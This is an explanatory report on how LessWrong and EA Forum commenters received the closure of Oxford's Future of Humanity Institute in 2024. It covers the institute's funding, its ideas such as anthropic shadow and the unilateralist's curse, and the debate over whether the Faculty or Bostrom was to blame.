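# How LessWrong and the EA Forum received the Future of Humanity Institute's final report, April 2024

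## What was FHI, and where was its closure discussed?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied large questions about humanity's prospects, especially existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term potential. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding, and it ran until 16 April 2024. Anders Sandberg, who had worked there since January 2006, published a history of the institute when the closure was announced. Over the next two weeks, people on LessWrong and the EA Forum argued about what FHI had achieved, who was to blame for its closure, and whether anyone should try to build another.

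Both forums had ties to the institute, and most of the people who wrote about the closure already knew the institute. LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI risk, grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI helped to start in 2006. The EA Forum is the main online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Toby Ord, one of FHI's senior researchers, helped found the movement.

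### A three-year project

FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty), which controlled its hiring and fundraising. Its first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's magazine history based on interviews with former staff, reports that Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history, and that a small portion went to Bostrom's project. The final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), puts FHI's share at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, including extensions. On that budget, FHI's early staff consisted of Bostrom and three salaried researchers, who sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to cover their costs.

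Until 2016, about 60% of FHI's funding came from the Oxford Martin School, the body that distributed Martin's gift. The reinsurer Amlin gave another 20%, for work on systemic risk in insurance, and private donors gave the rest. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller on the dangers of advanced AI, brought the institute new funders. The largest was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, which gave £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times the total that Sandberg lists from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors for the years before. The donation behind it was then the largest in the Faculty's history.

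FHI reached around 40 staff just before the pandemic, not counting interns, summer fellows and visitors. By then, Ough writes, it had grown larger than the Faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. FHI did not close for lack of money, and it never spent a large part of the 2018 grant. In Sandberg's account, the Faculty at first lacked the administrative capacity to hire people for FHI and later stopped the hiring.

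### From the freeze to the closure

The end took more than three years.

- 2020: The Faculty stopped FHI from hiring and from raising funds.
- 2021: The Governance of AI Program, by then FHI's largest team, left the university and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In August Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's two-year programme for young researchers, resigned.
- June 2022: Tanya Singh, a senior member of the operations staff, left. FHI had shrunk to the size it had been in 2017.
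- January 2023: Bostrom published a racist email he had sent in 1996, together with an apology, on learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and he returned to his duties in August.
- Late 2023: The Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff.
- March 2024: A university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and that he would have to give his computer back.
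- 16 April 2024: FHI closed, and a landing page with a four-paragraph statement replaced its website.

Nearly all of this account comes from FHI's side. The closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute website matches Sandberg's report on the freeze, the contracts and the final date, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Ord, who posted it, was a member of FHI. For much of the rest, Ough (2025) drew on interviews with former staff in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book on people who work to prevent catastrophes. Oxford answered his detailed questions with a short general statement. The sequence of events is not in dispute, but the freeze was not absolute. Ough dates the hiring stop to late 2020 and says it was occasionally eased for short periods through negotiation.

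At least one outsider suspected that FHI was closing before any announcement. In *barkbellowroar's quick takes*, a series of short posts on the EA Forum, barkbellowroar wrote that FHI "may be permanently shut down" and asked whether anyone in Oxford could confirm it. The post describes Bostrom's next book as due on 27 March, so it predates the closure by some weeks. The best clue in it was Bostrom's website, where he had begun to write about FHI in the past tense and said that it had "basically served out its purpose". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had also dropped FHI from its website footer in early 2023, but this was a weaker clue because the same edit removed several other organisations that were still running. Someone replied that FHI's news page and publications list had not been updated since 2021.

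Insiders had known for longer. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong through the Berkeley organisation Lightcone, wrote afterwards that he had expected the closure "in some form or another" for a year or two. On LessWrong, another commenter complained that the news had come out of nowhere and asked why nobody had warned people while there was still time to protest.

### The final report

Sandberg's report is about seventy pages long. Oxford's research repository holds a copy, listed under Future of Humanity Institute (2024) and deposited on 12 April, so he had finished it before the closure was public. He calls it both an epitaph and an oral history "from some of its members".

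The report's proportions differ from those of the debate that followed. It opens with a short presentation of the institute and twelve pages of history. More than thirty pages then cover the research by topic, from existential risk to whole brain emulation (the idea of copying a human mind onto a computer). Shorter parts cover the concepts FHI coined and its work with the public. Five pages of "Learnings" discuss what FHI did well, where it failed and what anyone who wants to start a similar institute should consider. The appendices contain the institute's formal goals over time, its logos and some photographs. Sandberg gives the freeze, the contracts and the closing date a single short paragraph, though he complains about the Faculty's bureaucracy at more length.

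Sandberg also warns in the preamble that the account will "not be unbiased, nor complete". Other former members sent him comments, but the perspective is his own, and he expects they would have emphasised different things. He had spent eighteen years at FHI and was writing about the Faculty that had just closed it, so his criticisms of FHI, such as its neglect of university politics, are more credible than his praise of it or his complaints about the Faculty.

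He published a more personal essay alongside it, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024). In it he declined to put a value on the institute because he thought such judgements need time, but users of the forums judged it without waiting.

### Four threads

On the morning of 17 April, harfe (2024) posted the first notice on the EA Forum, a single line in *harfe's Quick takes* with a link to FHI's new landing page. Less than three hours later, gwern, a well-known independent writer, posted the closing statement on LessWrong. Half an hour after that, Pablo Stafforini, writing as Pablo (2024), shared the report itself on the EA Forum in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Early the next morning, Habryka posted *Express interest in an FHI of the West* on LessWrong, a call for people who might join or fund a successor hosted by Lightcone.

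The table shows each thread's karma, which is its score from members' votes. The LessWrong figures come from GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to that forum. The figures for Stafforini's post come from the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* topic page.

| Thread | Forum | Posted (April 2024) | Karma | Comments | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harfe | EA Forum | 17th, 11:14 | 39 | 10 | Bostrom's reputation, Oxford's motives |
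| gwern | LessWrong | 17th, 13:54 | 176 | 22 | Why FHI closed, who had known |
| Pablo | EA Forum | 17th, 14:25 | 224 | 89 | FHI's ideas, overworked staff, the Faculty, short contracts |
| *Express interest in an FHI of the West* | LessWrong | 18th, 03:32 | 268 | 41 | What a successor would need |

Former staff wrote most of the substantive comments in Stafforini's thread. Carrick Flynn, who had worked in FHI's operations, described how that work affected the people who did it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator before becoming founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a sister institute at Cambridge, also commented, as did Cotton-Barratt. Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar posting as finm, listed the ideas he thought FHI could claim credit for. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, an outsider, found the fundraising freeze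 shocking and objected to the report's praise for short-term contracts. Most of the other commenters were forum regulars with no stated connection to FHI, and nobody wrote on behalf of the Faculty.

LessWrong users discussed FHI's past less than EA Forum users did. The short thread under gwern's post contains some guesses at the cause of the closure, a comparison with another Oxford institute that had got on better with the Faculty, and a joke about how many dons it takes to change a lightbulb. Less than fourteen hours after that thread opened, Habryka started a second one about what should come next, which drew nearly twice as many comments. On the EA Forum, people kept discussing FHI itself and argued over it. The longest argument was between Habryka and Ó hÉigeartaigh, about whether Bostrom had handled relations with the university badly or had been right to put independence first.

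The opening posts probably explain some of the contrast. gwern linked to the closing statement, which has four paragraphs and mentions "administrative headwinds" but no mistakes by FHI. Stafforini pasted in the "Learnings", including their section on failure, but left out the history. Readers of his post therefore read FHI's self-criticism before they learned about the freeze, and the commenter Arepo had to copy the relevant lines of the closing statement into the thread for anyone wondering why the institute had shut.

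The two forums had some commenters in common, however, including Habryka and Stafforini. Habryka also copied Moorhouse's list from the EA Forum into a footnote on LessWrong to show what the world owed to FHI, so the forums' agreement on that point partly reflects a single comment that appeared on both.

### What karma and comments can show

On both forums, a vote from a member with a lot of karma counts for more than a newcomer's, and a post's total does not show how many people voted or why. An upvote on a closure notice might express grief, gratitude or just the wish that others see the news. In GreaterWrong's ranking for April 2024, Habryka's proposal came fifth and gwern's notice thirteenth, behind an April Fools' album (575 points), a post about seed oil (358) and an anecdote about the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as told by his sister (209). A notice of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's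 death, posted two days after gwern's, got 150 points and five comments. LessWrong's readers cared about FHI's end by the standard of what they usually read, but the scores do not support a much finer conclusion.

Vote totals are a particularly poor guide to who was right. In Stafforini's thread, Flynn's comment that Oxford had killed FHI has a score of 196, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's comment that Bostrom's handling of the Faculty was probably the largest single cause has 54. Voters rewarded both, and the gap could be because Flynn's comment was mainly a tribute to exhausted colleagues, was at the top level of the thread, or went up two days earlier. The forum has a separate vote for agreement, but it doesn't show voters' reasons. Hamish McDoodles found "disagree" votes on his question about why FHI had needed to manage the relationship at all, and had to ask what the voters were objecting to.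 Within the hour, Rebecca replied that she could not see why he thought FHI had brought prestige to Oxford and not the other way round, and he conceded that Oxford lends prestige to anything associated with it. Under harfe's post, MathiasKB expressed some sympathy for Oxford's decision and ended up with 2 points. Jason then restated the point more neutrally for those who had voted "disagree".

The comments have a different weakness, since they come only from people who chose to write them. Three members (Linch, Rebecca and Hamish McDoodles) wrote at least sixteen of the 89 comments under Stafforini's post, one of which was an automatic summary. Most of the three members' comments were in a single argument over whether FHI had added to Oxford's prestige or benefited from it. Arguments can also drive people away. After the quarrel with Habryka, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that he would take part less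 on both forums and would hesitate more before criticising what their members hold dear. In the thread on a successor, one commenter told Habryka that many of the people he would most want to recruit probably did not read LessWrong regularly. Many of the people who could have explained Oxford's side probably did not read it regularly either.

Still, a few of the comments are good evidence about FHI itself because of who wrote them. Flynn reported that he had needed 308 emails to get one small grant, which the university had already accepted, into FHI's account. That is first-hand testimony about how the Faculty and the institute dealt with each other, and its value as evidence doesn't depend on the comment's score.

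## How did commenters judge FHI's intellectual legacy?

Most commenters judged FHI by its ideas, and most admired it. In the highest-scoring comment under Stafforini's post of Sandberg's report, Moorhouse credited FHI with fourteen ideas and three fields of research. He called the institute "staggeringly influential; more than many realise", and the comment's 199 karma suggests many readers agreed. MathiasKB replied that the ideas came up regularly in an ordinary week's thinking.

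Moorhouse gave the ideas in no particular order. They fall roughly into five groups.

| Subject | Ideas on Moorhouse's list |
|---|---|
| The long-term future | Existential risk; longtermism, the view that the long-term future matters enormously; existential hope, the chance that things go much better than expected |
| AI | The case that superintelligent AI could cause an existential catastrophe; comprehensive AI services, Eric Drexler's alternative to a single all-powerful agent |
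| Dangerous knowledge and technology | Information hazards; the vulnerable world hypothesis; the unilateralist's curse |
| Reasoning from thin evidence | Observer selection effects, including anthropic shadow; statistical limits on natural extinction rates; an explanation of why humans see no aliens |
| Ethics and priorities | Crucial considerations, which would overturn a whole plan; moral trade between people with different values; the reversal test for bias towards the status quo |

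### Three ideas about dangerous knowledge

An information hazard is true information that could do harm. For example, knowing how to make a virus spread more easily could help both vaccine designers and terrorists. Academics usually assume they should publish what they discover, and the concept gives them a reason to consider the harm first. Sandberg reports that FHI researchers applied the concept to biotechnology and helped other organisations with their policies on such information. He also explored the dangers of secrecy in *Scunthorpe*, a short story on the same blog as *Thoughts at the End of an Era*. In the story, a filter that engineers build to block recipes for plagues ends up suppressing criticism of itself.

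Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns technology more generally, holds that there may be a level of development at which a civilisation is almost certain to be devastated unless it achieves the right kind of global coordination. For example, someone might find a way to make a city-destroying bomb from materials sold in any hardware shop. Even if only one person in ten million wanted to use it, there would be about 800 such people in a world of eight billion. The hypothesis requires only that such a technology may exist, not that anyone has found it.

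The unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described in 2016, is a way that well-meaning people can cause harm. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish a result that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging publication to be a good idea. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one publishes. If one does, the other nine can't make the result secret again. With fifty laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is about 92%.

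The remedy is for the laboratories to defer to one another or, as Sandberg prefers, to set up institutions that coordinate them. If publication required at least two of the ten to favour it, the chance of a mistake would fall from 40% to about 9%. These figures hold only if the laboratories' errors are independent. Laboratories that had all read the same misleading paper would tend to make the same mistake, so requiring a second one to agree would help less.

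### How much of the credit belongs to FHI?

Moorhouse noted that the phrase "existential risk" was not new, but credited Bostrom with using it in a principled way to mean the loss of humanity's potential. Sandberg admitted that FHI was "not the only early actor" on many of its topics, and that many of its associates had done most of the work of building the fields. He thought one of FHI's main contributions was giving researchers a stable home where others could visit and talk.

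He was less careful elsewhere in the report. He says that existential risk, astronomical waste (the value lost when humanity delays settling the universe) and differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones) were "originally invented at FHI". But according to his own references, all three come from papers that Bostrom published in 2002 and 2003, before FHI existed. Bostrom deserves the credit for these concepts, and he might well have kept producing such ideas without an institute.

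FHI has a stronger claim to credit for *Superintelligence*. Bostrom began it in 2009 as one chapter of a book on existential risk, and an FHI study group discussed the drafts and wrote related papers. But Sandberg says FHI "formalized many discussions" that people in the young field of AI safety were already having.

Moorhouse's list also reflects what EA Forum readers cared about in 2024. FHI's main early subject was the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or other technology to improve human abilities. The list includes only one idea from that work, the reversal test. Under this test, anyone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad must say whether lowering it would be good and, if not, why the present level is best.

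Moorhouse hedged his claims about the three research fields.

- **AI governance:** He understood FHI's programme, launched in 2017, to have been the first serious research effort on the subject. By April 2024 Sandberg could describe a worldwide network of think tanks and institutes, including GovAI.
- **Biological risk:** He called FHI's working group "fairly instrumental" in making the case for this work from about 2019. FHI was active somewhat earlier than that, since Andrew Snyder-Beattie represented it at a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention in December 2017.
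- **Digital minds:** This research asks whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. Moorhouse claimed precedence for FHI only if the subject grows into something like a field. The most developed work that Sandberg cites is a 2023 paper in which Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others assessed existing AI systems against neuroscientific theories of consciousness.

Some of FHI's research topics have moved elsewhere with its former staff. Moorhouse now works at Forethought, a research organisation. Forethought's *Fin Moorhouse* page lists a March 2025 paper he wrote with the philosopher William MacAskill on preparing for an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast AI progress. They also wrote two chapters of a series that, according to the EA Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, is about how to improve the futures in which humanity survives.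 That topic is close to what FHI researchers called existential hope.

### Was anthropic shadow a mistake?

Moorhouse's list mainly records which ideas were influential, and an influential idea can be wrong. Anthropic shadow is a good test case because it is on the list and a detailed objection to it appeared five months later.

The original argument is that history makes some catastrophes look rarer than they are, because nobody would be left to find traces of a disaster that killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) quantifies this with a simple model. In the model, a supervolcano erupts in a given period with probability P = 0.5, and humans survive an eruption with probability Q = 0.1.

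Suppose there are 1,000 planets like Earth. Volcanoes erupt on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets with no eruption. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or one in eleven, had an eruption. (If P is the probability of an eruption and Q is the probability of surviving one, this fraction is PQ/(1 − P + PQ).) The true probability of an eruption is one half, 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that "we should have no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. They thought the same bias could affect estimates for asteroid impacts and nearby exploding stars.

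Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues that it applies to the wrong question. Someone who already knew that P was one half should expect survivors to find few eruptions in their past. But scientists know how many eruptions there were and want to estimate P. Survival is also evidence about P, because people would probably not have lasted this long if eruptions were frequent and usually fatal. This lowers the estimate of P, the selection effect raises it, and the two cancel out.

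Suppose people have lived through 22 periods with two eruptions, a frequency of one in eleven. If P is the chance of an eruption in each period and Q is the chance of surviving one, the probability of that history is proportional to P²(1 − P)²⁰ × Q². Q² is the same whatever P is, so it doesn't affect comparisons between values of P. The rest is the formula for two heads in 22 tosses of a biased coin, and it makes the history about 5,000 times more probable if P is one in eleven than if P is one half. The observed frequency is therefore a reasonable estimate of P.

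Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would be alive whatever happened on Earth. She studies Earth's geological record and estimates P in the ordinary way. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same record. He could never have found a fatal eruption in it, but Thomas argues that people should go by the evidence they have, not by the evidence they could have had. The argument depends on whether Jack learns anything about volcanoes from being Jack and not Jill. Thomas thinks he doesn't, since both of them exist in every scenario that fits what they know. Thomas expects more dispute over his assumption that ordinary reasoning about chances still applies when an event affects how many people ever live.

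The objection barely affects another item on Moorhouse's list, the limits on natural extinction rates. Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 200,000 years humans have existed to argue that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is very unlikely to be above about one in 14,000. They then checked whether a selection effect undermined this estimate. Thomas says this check was unnecessary and the original estimate stands.

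Thomas's paper persuaded most of the people who discussed it at length on the EA Forum. Rose (2024), who linked to it in the post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, put the chance of eventually agreeing with it entirely at over 80%. Cotton-Barratt thought the paper was the first piece to explain both why the argument for anthropic shadow looks convincing and why it fails. Will Howard objected with an example in which, he argued, Jack should be more cautious than Jill when betting on the next round. He then simulated the example, found that the ordinary method gave Jack the best strategy too, and withdrew the objection.

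The most interesting resistance came from the blogger Scott Alexander and from Lukas Finnveden, who both asked what happens if there are many inhabited planets. In Finnveden's example, survivors should give the more dangerous hypothesis a probability of 38.5% under one theory of how to reason about one's own existence, and 35.7% under a rival theory. The commenter trammell replied that the difference came from a separate puzzle, the doomsday argument, and Finnveden found the reply compelling. A version of anthropic shadow may still be defensible for someone who compares themselves only with people at the same stage of their civilisation's history. Neither Finnveden nor trammell knew of anyone who had argued for that, and Finnveden called it "kind of a wild reference class". The 2010 argument, at least in its original form, looks mistaken.

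*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford 2022) had made much the same objection on the EA Forum before Moorhouse wrote his list, but the post had only 28 karma when Thomas's paper came out. Rose observed that people in effective altruism often talked as if anthropic shadow were real. trammell, who had believed in it too, admitted that they "can be quick to assume a position is true" when thoughtful people have endorsed it.

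### Sandberg's doubts

Sandberg had expressed a similar worry in *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, where he wrote that if FHI's ideas had gone wrong anywhere, it was probably in a "shared model of the world and future" that needed more constant challenge. He wanted more institutes like FHI that did not think alike, so that they could criticise one another. He also conceded that FHI had not always reached the deepest substance of a problem, and that its researchers had often "just marked a likely mining spot" and moved on.

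The case of anthropic shadow partly supports his worry and his remedy. Sandberg co-wrote the 2010 paper, and in the final report he still described the effect as an important potential bias. The correction came from the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a separate Oxford institute with related interests, though it had some ties to FHI. A photograph in Sandberg's report is captioned as a joint meeting of the two institutes, with Thomas, Bostrom and Sandberg present, and Thomas thanked Ord for comments on his paper.

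### Did FHI bring Oxford prestige?

Commenters also disagreed about how FHI's ideas looked from inside Oxford. Hamish McDoodles soon conceded the point about prestige to Rebecca, but Linch argued that FHI would have given Oxford more prestige than it got in return, especially if the university had let it thrive. Linch expected history to forget most academic philosophy, even from the best universities, but thought FHI's work could plausibly be an exception.

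Rebecca answered that influence and prestige differ. People may use an idea without knowing who thought of it, and a thinker may impress powerful people who would rather not mention him in public. Her extreme example was Andrew Tate, an online personality who is very influential but has no prestige. Linch saw prestige as little more than influence that has become visible and aged, much as old money is new money that has aged.

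Arepo thought Linch was judging from inside the group, and wrote that Moorhouse's list would look to an ordinary philosophy faculty like very few papers for a department that had run for nearly two decades. This was a little unfair, because Moorhouse had listed ideas, not publications. FHI reported 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters between November 2005 and July 2007 alone, although by Sandberg's account some of that work was done to satisfy grants. But Arepo was right on the main point, that a list of papers effective altruists admire can't show that the university misjudged its own interests. Arepo took no firm view on whether it had.

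Linch replied that Bostrom exchanged feedback with kings. Arepo searched and found only an event that the King of Sweden had also attended, and Linch referred Arepo to the acknowledgements in *Superintelligence*. Cotton-Barratt compared the prestige FHI got from Oxford early on to a loan that FHI would later repay with interest. He granted that the comparison was imperfect, since FHI would not lose any prestige by repaying it. Still, it explains how both sides could be right about different periods, and why a faculty might see the drawbacks of an institute well before the benefits.

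On LessWrong, jimrandomh compared FHI with Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which had a better relationship with the Faculty. The comparison suggests that an institute working on a related subject could keep the Faculty's support, but it doesn't show which institute had better ideas.

### The Guardian's assessment

A much harsher verdict came from outside the two forums twelve days after the closure. *‘Eugenics on steroids’* (Anthony, 2024), a Guardian article, noted how quickly FHI had won admirers among Silicon Valley billionaires, and its headline described FHI's legacy as "toxic and contested". Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, had already used the phrase "eugenics on steroids" in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, a Truthdig essay arguing that longtermism had inherited many of the prejudices of the eugenics movement.

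The charge applies most directly to FHI's research into human enhancement, which included a 2014 paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom on selecting embryos for cognitive ability. Moorhouse's list includes almost nothing from that research. FHI's admirers and critics were largely judging different parts of its work. A reader could accept the criticism of the enhancement research and still find the unilateralist's curse useful, since its arithmetic doesn't depend on views about genetics.

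EA Forum members who discussed the Guardian article mostly thought it unfair, and one dismissed it as a string of loosely connected anecdotes. They spent more time on the damage it might do to effective altruism than on FHI's research. One commenter called for a rebuttal from someone credible in the British part of the movement. Another user accused members of complacency about racism and argued that an association with eugenics and far-right views on race could do more harm than the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the movement. That comment fell to −43 karma. A different user thought the comment was overstated but within the forum's rules, and found the score itself worrying.

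## Whom did commenters hold responsible for the closure?

The first commenters to assign blame mostly blamed Oxford. Within three days a former FHI administrator had blamed Bostrom, and others suggested the institute's rapid growth, its political advocacy and the old email that Bostrom published in 2023 as causes. Commenters often did not distinguish the Faculty's decision to stop FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 from its decision to let the last contracts lapse in late 2023, although some of the explanations fit one decision much better than the other.

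### Did the Faculty smother FHI?

Flynn was the bluntest in blaming Oxford. He wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it" and that the struggle had lasted years. His main evidence was that he had needed 308 emails to get one approved grant released. People at FHI jokingly made that number a unit of administrative work, "the Oxford". Sandberg gives the same account in the final report, describing FHI's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". On LessWrong, Habryka called it a "slow smothering", but added that he didn't really understand the university's perspective.

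The emails show how much work a small grant could require of FHI, but not why. Flynn did not say what they were about, and a correspondence that long could have resulted from a hostile office, an understaffed office, or FHI repeatedly getting the procedure wrong.

Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, gave Ough an example with higher stakes. He had led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, and a philanthropic funder offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world before a possible second wave. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because FHI would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Kulveit blamed this on universities processing grants too slowly for such a fast-moving crisis.

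Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the Faculty intended the freeze to stifle FHI's work. Bostrom told Ough that new rules and procedures in 2019 or 2020 had thrown "sand into the gears", and that he wished he had closed the institute himself then. Staff also suspected the Faculty of sabotaging a plan to move FHI to the Faculty of Physics. They had experienced the effects of the Faculty's decisions but were guessing at its motives, and Ough cites no document or Faculty source that confirms their suspicions.

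Ough's article describes the freeze as a shock to FHI, but Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, adds that in 2019 staff had drawn up a list of threats to the institute's existence. Many staff suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze.

### The £10 million in the bank

Chappell wondered whether the university had damaged its own finances for the sake of academic politics. Another commenter, AnotherAnonymousFTXAccount, replied that FHI had "at least ~£10m sitting in the bank in 2020", so a ban on fundraising could not have caused the closure. This commenter thought the better question was what problems at FHI could have driven the Faculty to such an unusual step.

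The commenter inferred the £10m figure. In the passage quoted to support it, Sandberg's report states only that "a large part" of the £13.3m grant from 2018 would remain unspent. Sandberg gives no bank balance for 2020. A £10m balance would be three-quarters of that grant, which is possible but unproven.

The commenter was probably right that the fundraising ban did little immediate harm. The hiring ban was much more dangerous because FHI appointed people for only two or three years at a time. Sandberg roughly estimated that about 30% of them were offered an extension. At that rate, a 40-person institute that could not replace anyone would shrink to about 12 within three years. The real decline was less regular, since the Faculty sometimes allowed exceptions and GovAI left as a group, but the Faculty could still bring FHI close to its end without dismissing anyone. In *Thoughts at the End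 of an Era*, Sandberg acknowledged that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

### Did Bostrom mismanage the relationship?

On the EA Forum, Milena Canzler asked why Oxford had been so uncooperative. Hamish McDoodles offered some guesses, including fear for the university's reputation, jealousy among philosophers and ordinary incompetence. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that incompetence had indeed been a big factor, but on Bostrom's part. He predicted that Bostrom's handling of the Faculty would prove the largest single cause of the closure. He later explained that he had reused the question's wording and applied it to Bostrom because he was frustrated that people were considering only answers in which the university was at fault. He said he would have phrased it differently in another context, but he stood by the claim.

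Ó hÉigeartaigh's best evidence was a story from 2011, when he arrived at FHI. Colleagues there regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh met him and arranged to discuss FHI's plans with him every month. Nearly everything FHI wanted turned out to be possible, though FHI sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. By not doing so, it had been making a lot of extra work for the administrator. He was soon working overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and once came in on Easter Monday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

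Ó hÉigeartaigh also recalled Bostrom being stubborn about many small things, such as expensive cups and fonts, and treating disagreements as battles to win against the university. He thought these fights used up both sides' time, and goodwill that FHI needed for more important requests. Ough heard about similar irritants. The Faculty criticised FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. It also ended up paying the monthly charges on a SIM card that FHI had bought for a visitor and forgotten to cancel.

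The story about the administrator is good evidence that cooperation was possible in 2011, but weaker evidence that it still was in 2020. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected that by the later years the friction was too entrenched to be repaired this way. The people involved had also changed, and several FHI staff told Ough that relations got worse after Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018.

Two other insiders supported part of his case. In the final report's "Where we failed" section, Sandberg admits that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the Faculty. He says FHI made serious missteps several times because it misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and that it "somewhat failed" to replace its informal structure as it grew. The concession is substantial but narrower than Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted, since Sandberg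 writes "we" throughout, does not single out Bostrom and does not rank the causes.

Cotton-Barratt had been more direct in his resignation letter of August 2021, which he showed to Ough. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who harmed FHI by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university. The letter is especially useful as evidence because he wrote it almost three years before the closure, when he still hoped that FHI could improve. It may also have done some damage, because someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed it to the Faculty. Bostrom told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

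Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who had become a critic of FHI's research, told Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and overrode signs of trouble. She thought his stubbornness might suit a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a political environment. Another former colleague described Bostrom as "an extreme stickler for rules", but this was about his suspension in 2023, when the university forbade him to contact his staff. It doesn't rule out that he had spent years fighting over procedures.

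### Did independence require a fight?

Habryka disagreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh's whole way of judging Bostrom. He thought FHI had kept its intellectual independence for longer than any comparable institution, and that this mattered more than how it ended. By contrast, he thought CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, another Cambridge centre where Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked, had given in to outside pressure and produced worse ideas as a result, so he trusted Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement about FHI less. He granted that Bostrom had probably made many mistakes with the university, but thought this sort of conflict forces people into visible errors. He also granted that others, such as Flynn and Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, might deserve some of the credit for FHI's success.

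Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Habryka was conflating three things that sometimes overlapped, but often only slightly: intellectual integrity, following the host's administrative procedures, and looking after the relationship. He argued that an institute that is going to be unusual in its research has all the more reason to be easy to deal with on everything else. He said FHI had instead suffered heavily for being uncooperative on matters that made little or no difference to its ideas.

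Most of the examples given support Ó hÉigeartaigh on this point, which is the crux of the disagreement. Nobody explained how fonts, cups or a SIM card protected FHI's research. Hiring is a harder case, because Sandberg reports that it was almost impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline was not philosophy, and FHI could hardly have given way on that without changing what it studied. Ó hÉigeartaigh allowed for such cases. He said that decisions that protected FHI's integrity had sometimes done Bostrom real harm, and that he himself would not always have had the courage to make them. He thought Bostrom's stubbornness had produced both FHI's independence and its administrative trouble, and wished Bostrom had been more selective about when to be stubborn.

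Flynn, whose comment had started the case against Oxford, did not side with Habryka. He said he divided the blame differently from Ó hÉigeartaigh, but that Ó hÉigeartaigh's four years of first-hand experience should be taken seriously, even though Flynn had three and a half years of his own. He also credited Ó hÉigeartaigh with helping to keep FHI open through careful work with the Faculty.

Habryka then talked privately with other people who had been at FHI and moved some way towards Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. He became more sympathetic to the worry that people were rewriting history to make the university a bogeyman. He still thought Oxford had done some unreasonable things, but he could now see the case that a lack of empathy and practicality on FHI's side had harmed both institutions. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Oxford had behaved very badly at points, but not much worse than one should expect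 from an ancient institution with more than 10,000 employees. He thought the relationship had by the end become like a failing marriage, in which each side interpreted everything the other did in the worst way.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a specific criticism of Bostrom's administration, and Habryka's reply questioned his trustworthiness and the value of his career. Ó hÉigeartaigh found this stressful and upsetting, and said that this and a few similar experiences were why he planned to post less. Habryka told his critics that Ó hÉigeartaigh had been the first to criticise an individual, and that nobody should have to document every negative judgement when praise needs no evidence. Linch agreed with Habryka that FHI had outperformed more conventional institutes, but thought he had escalated the argument. Other former staff could check Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, which was about how one relationship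 had been managed, but Habryka's claims about him were vaguer and harder to test.

### Had FHI outgrown its place?

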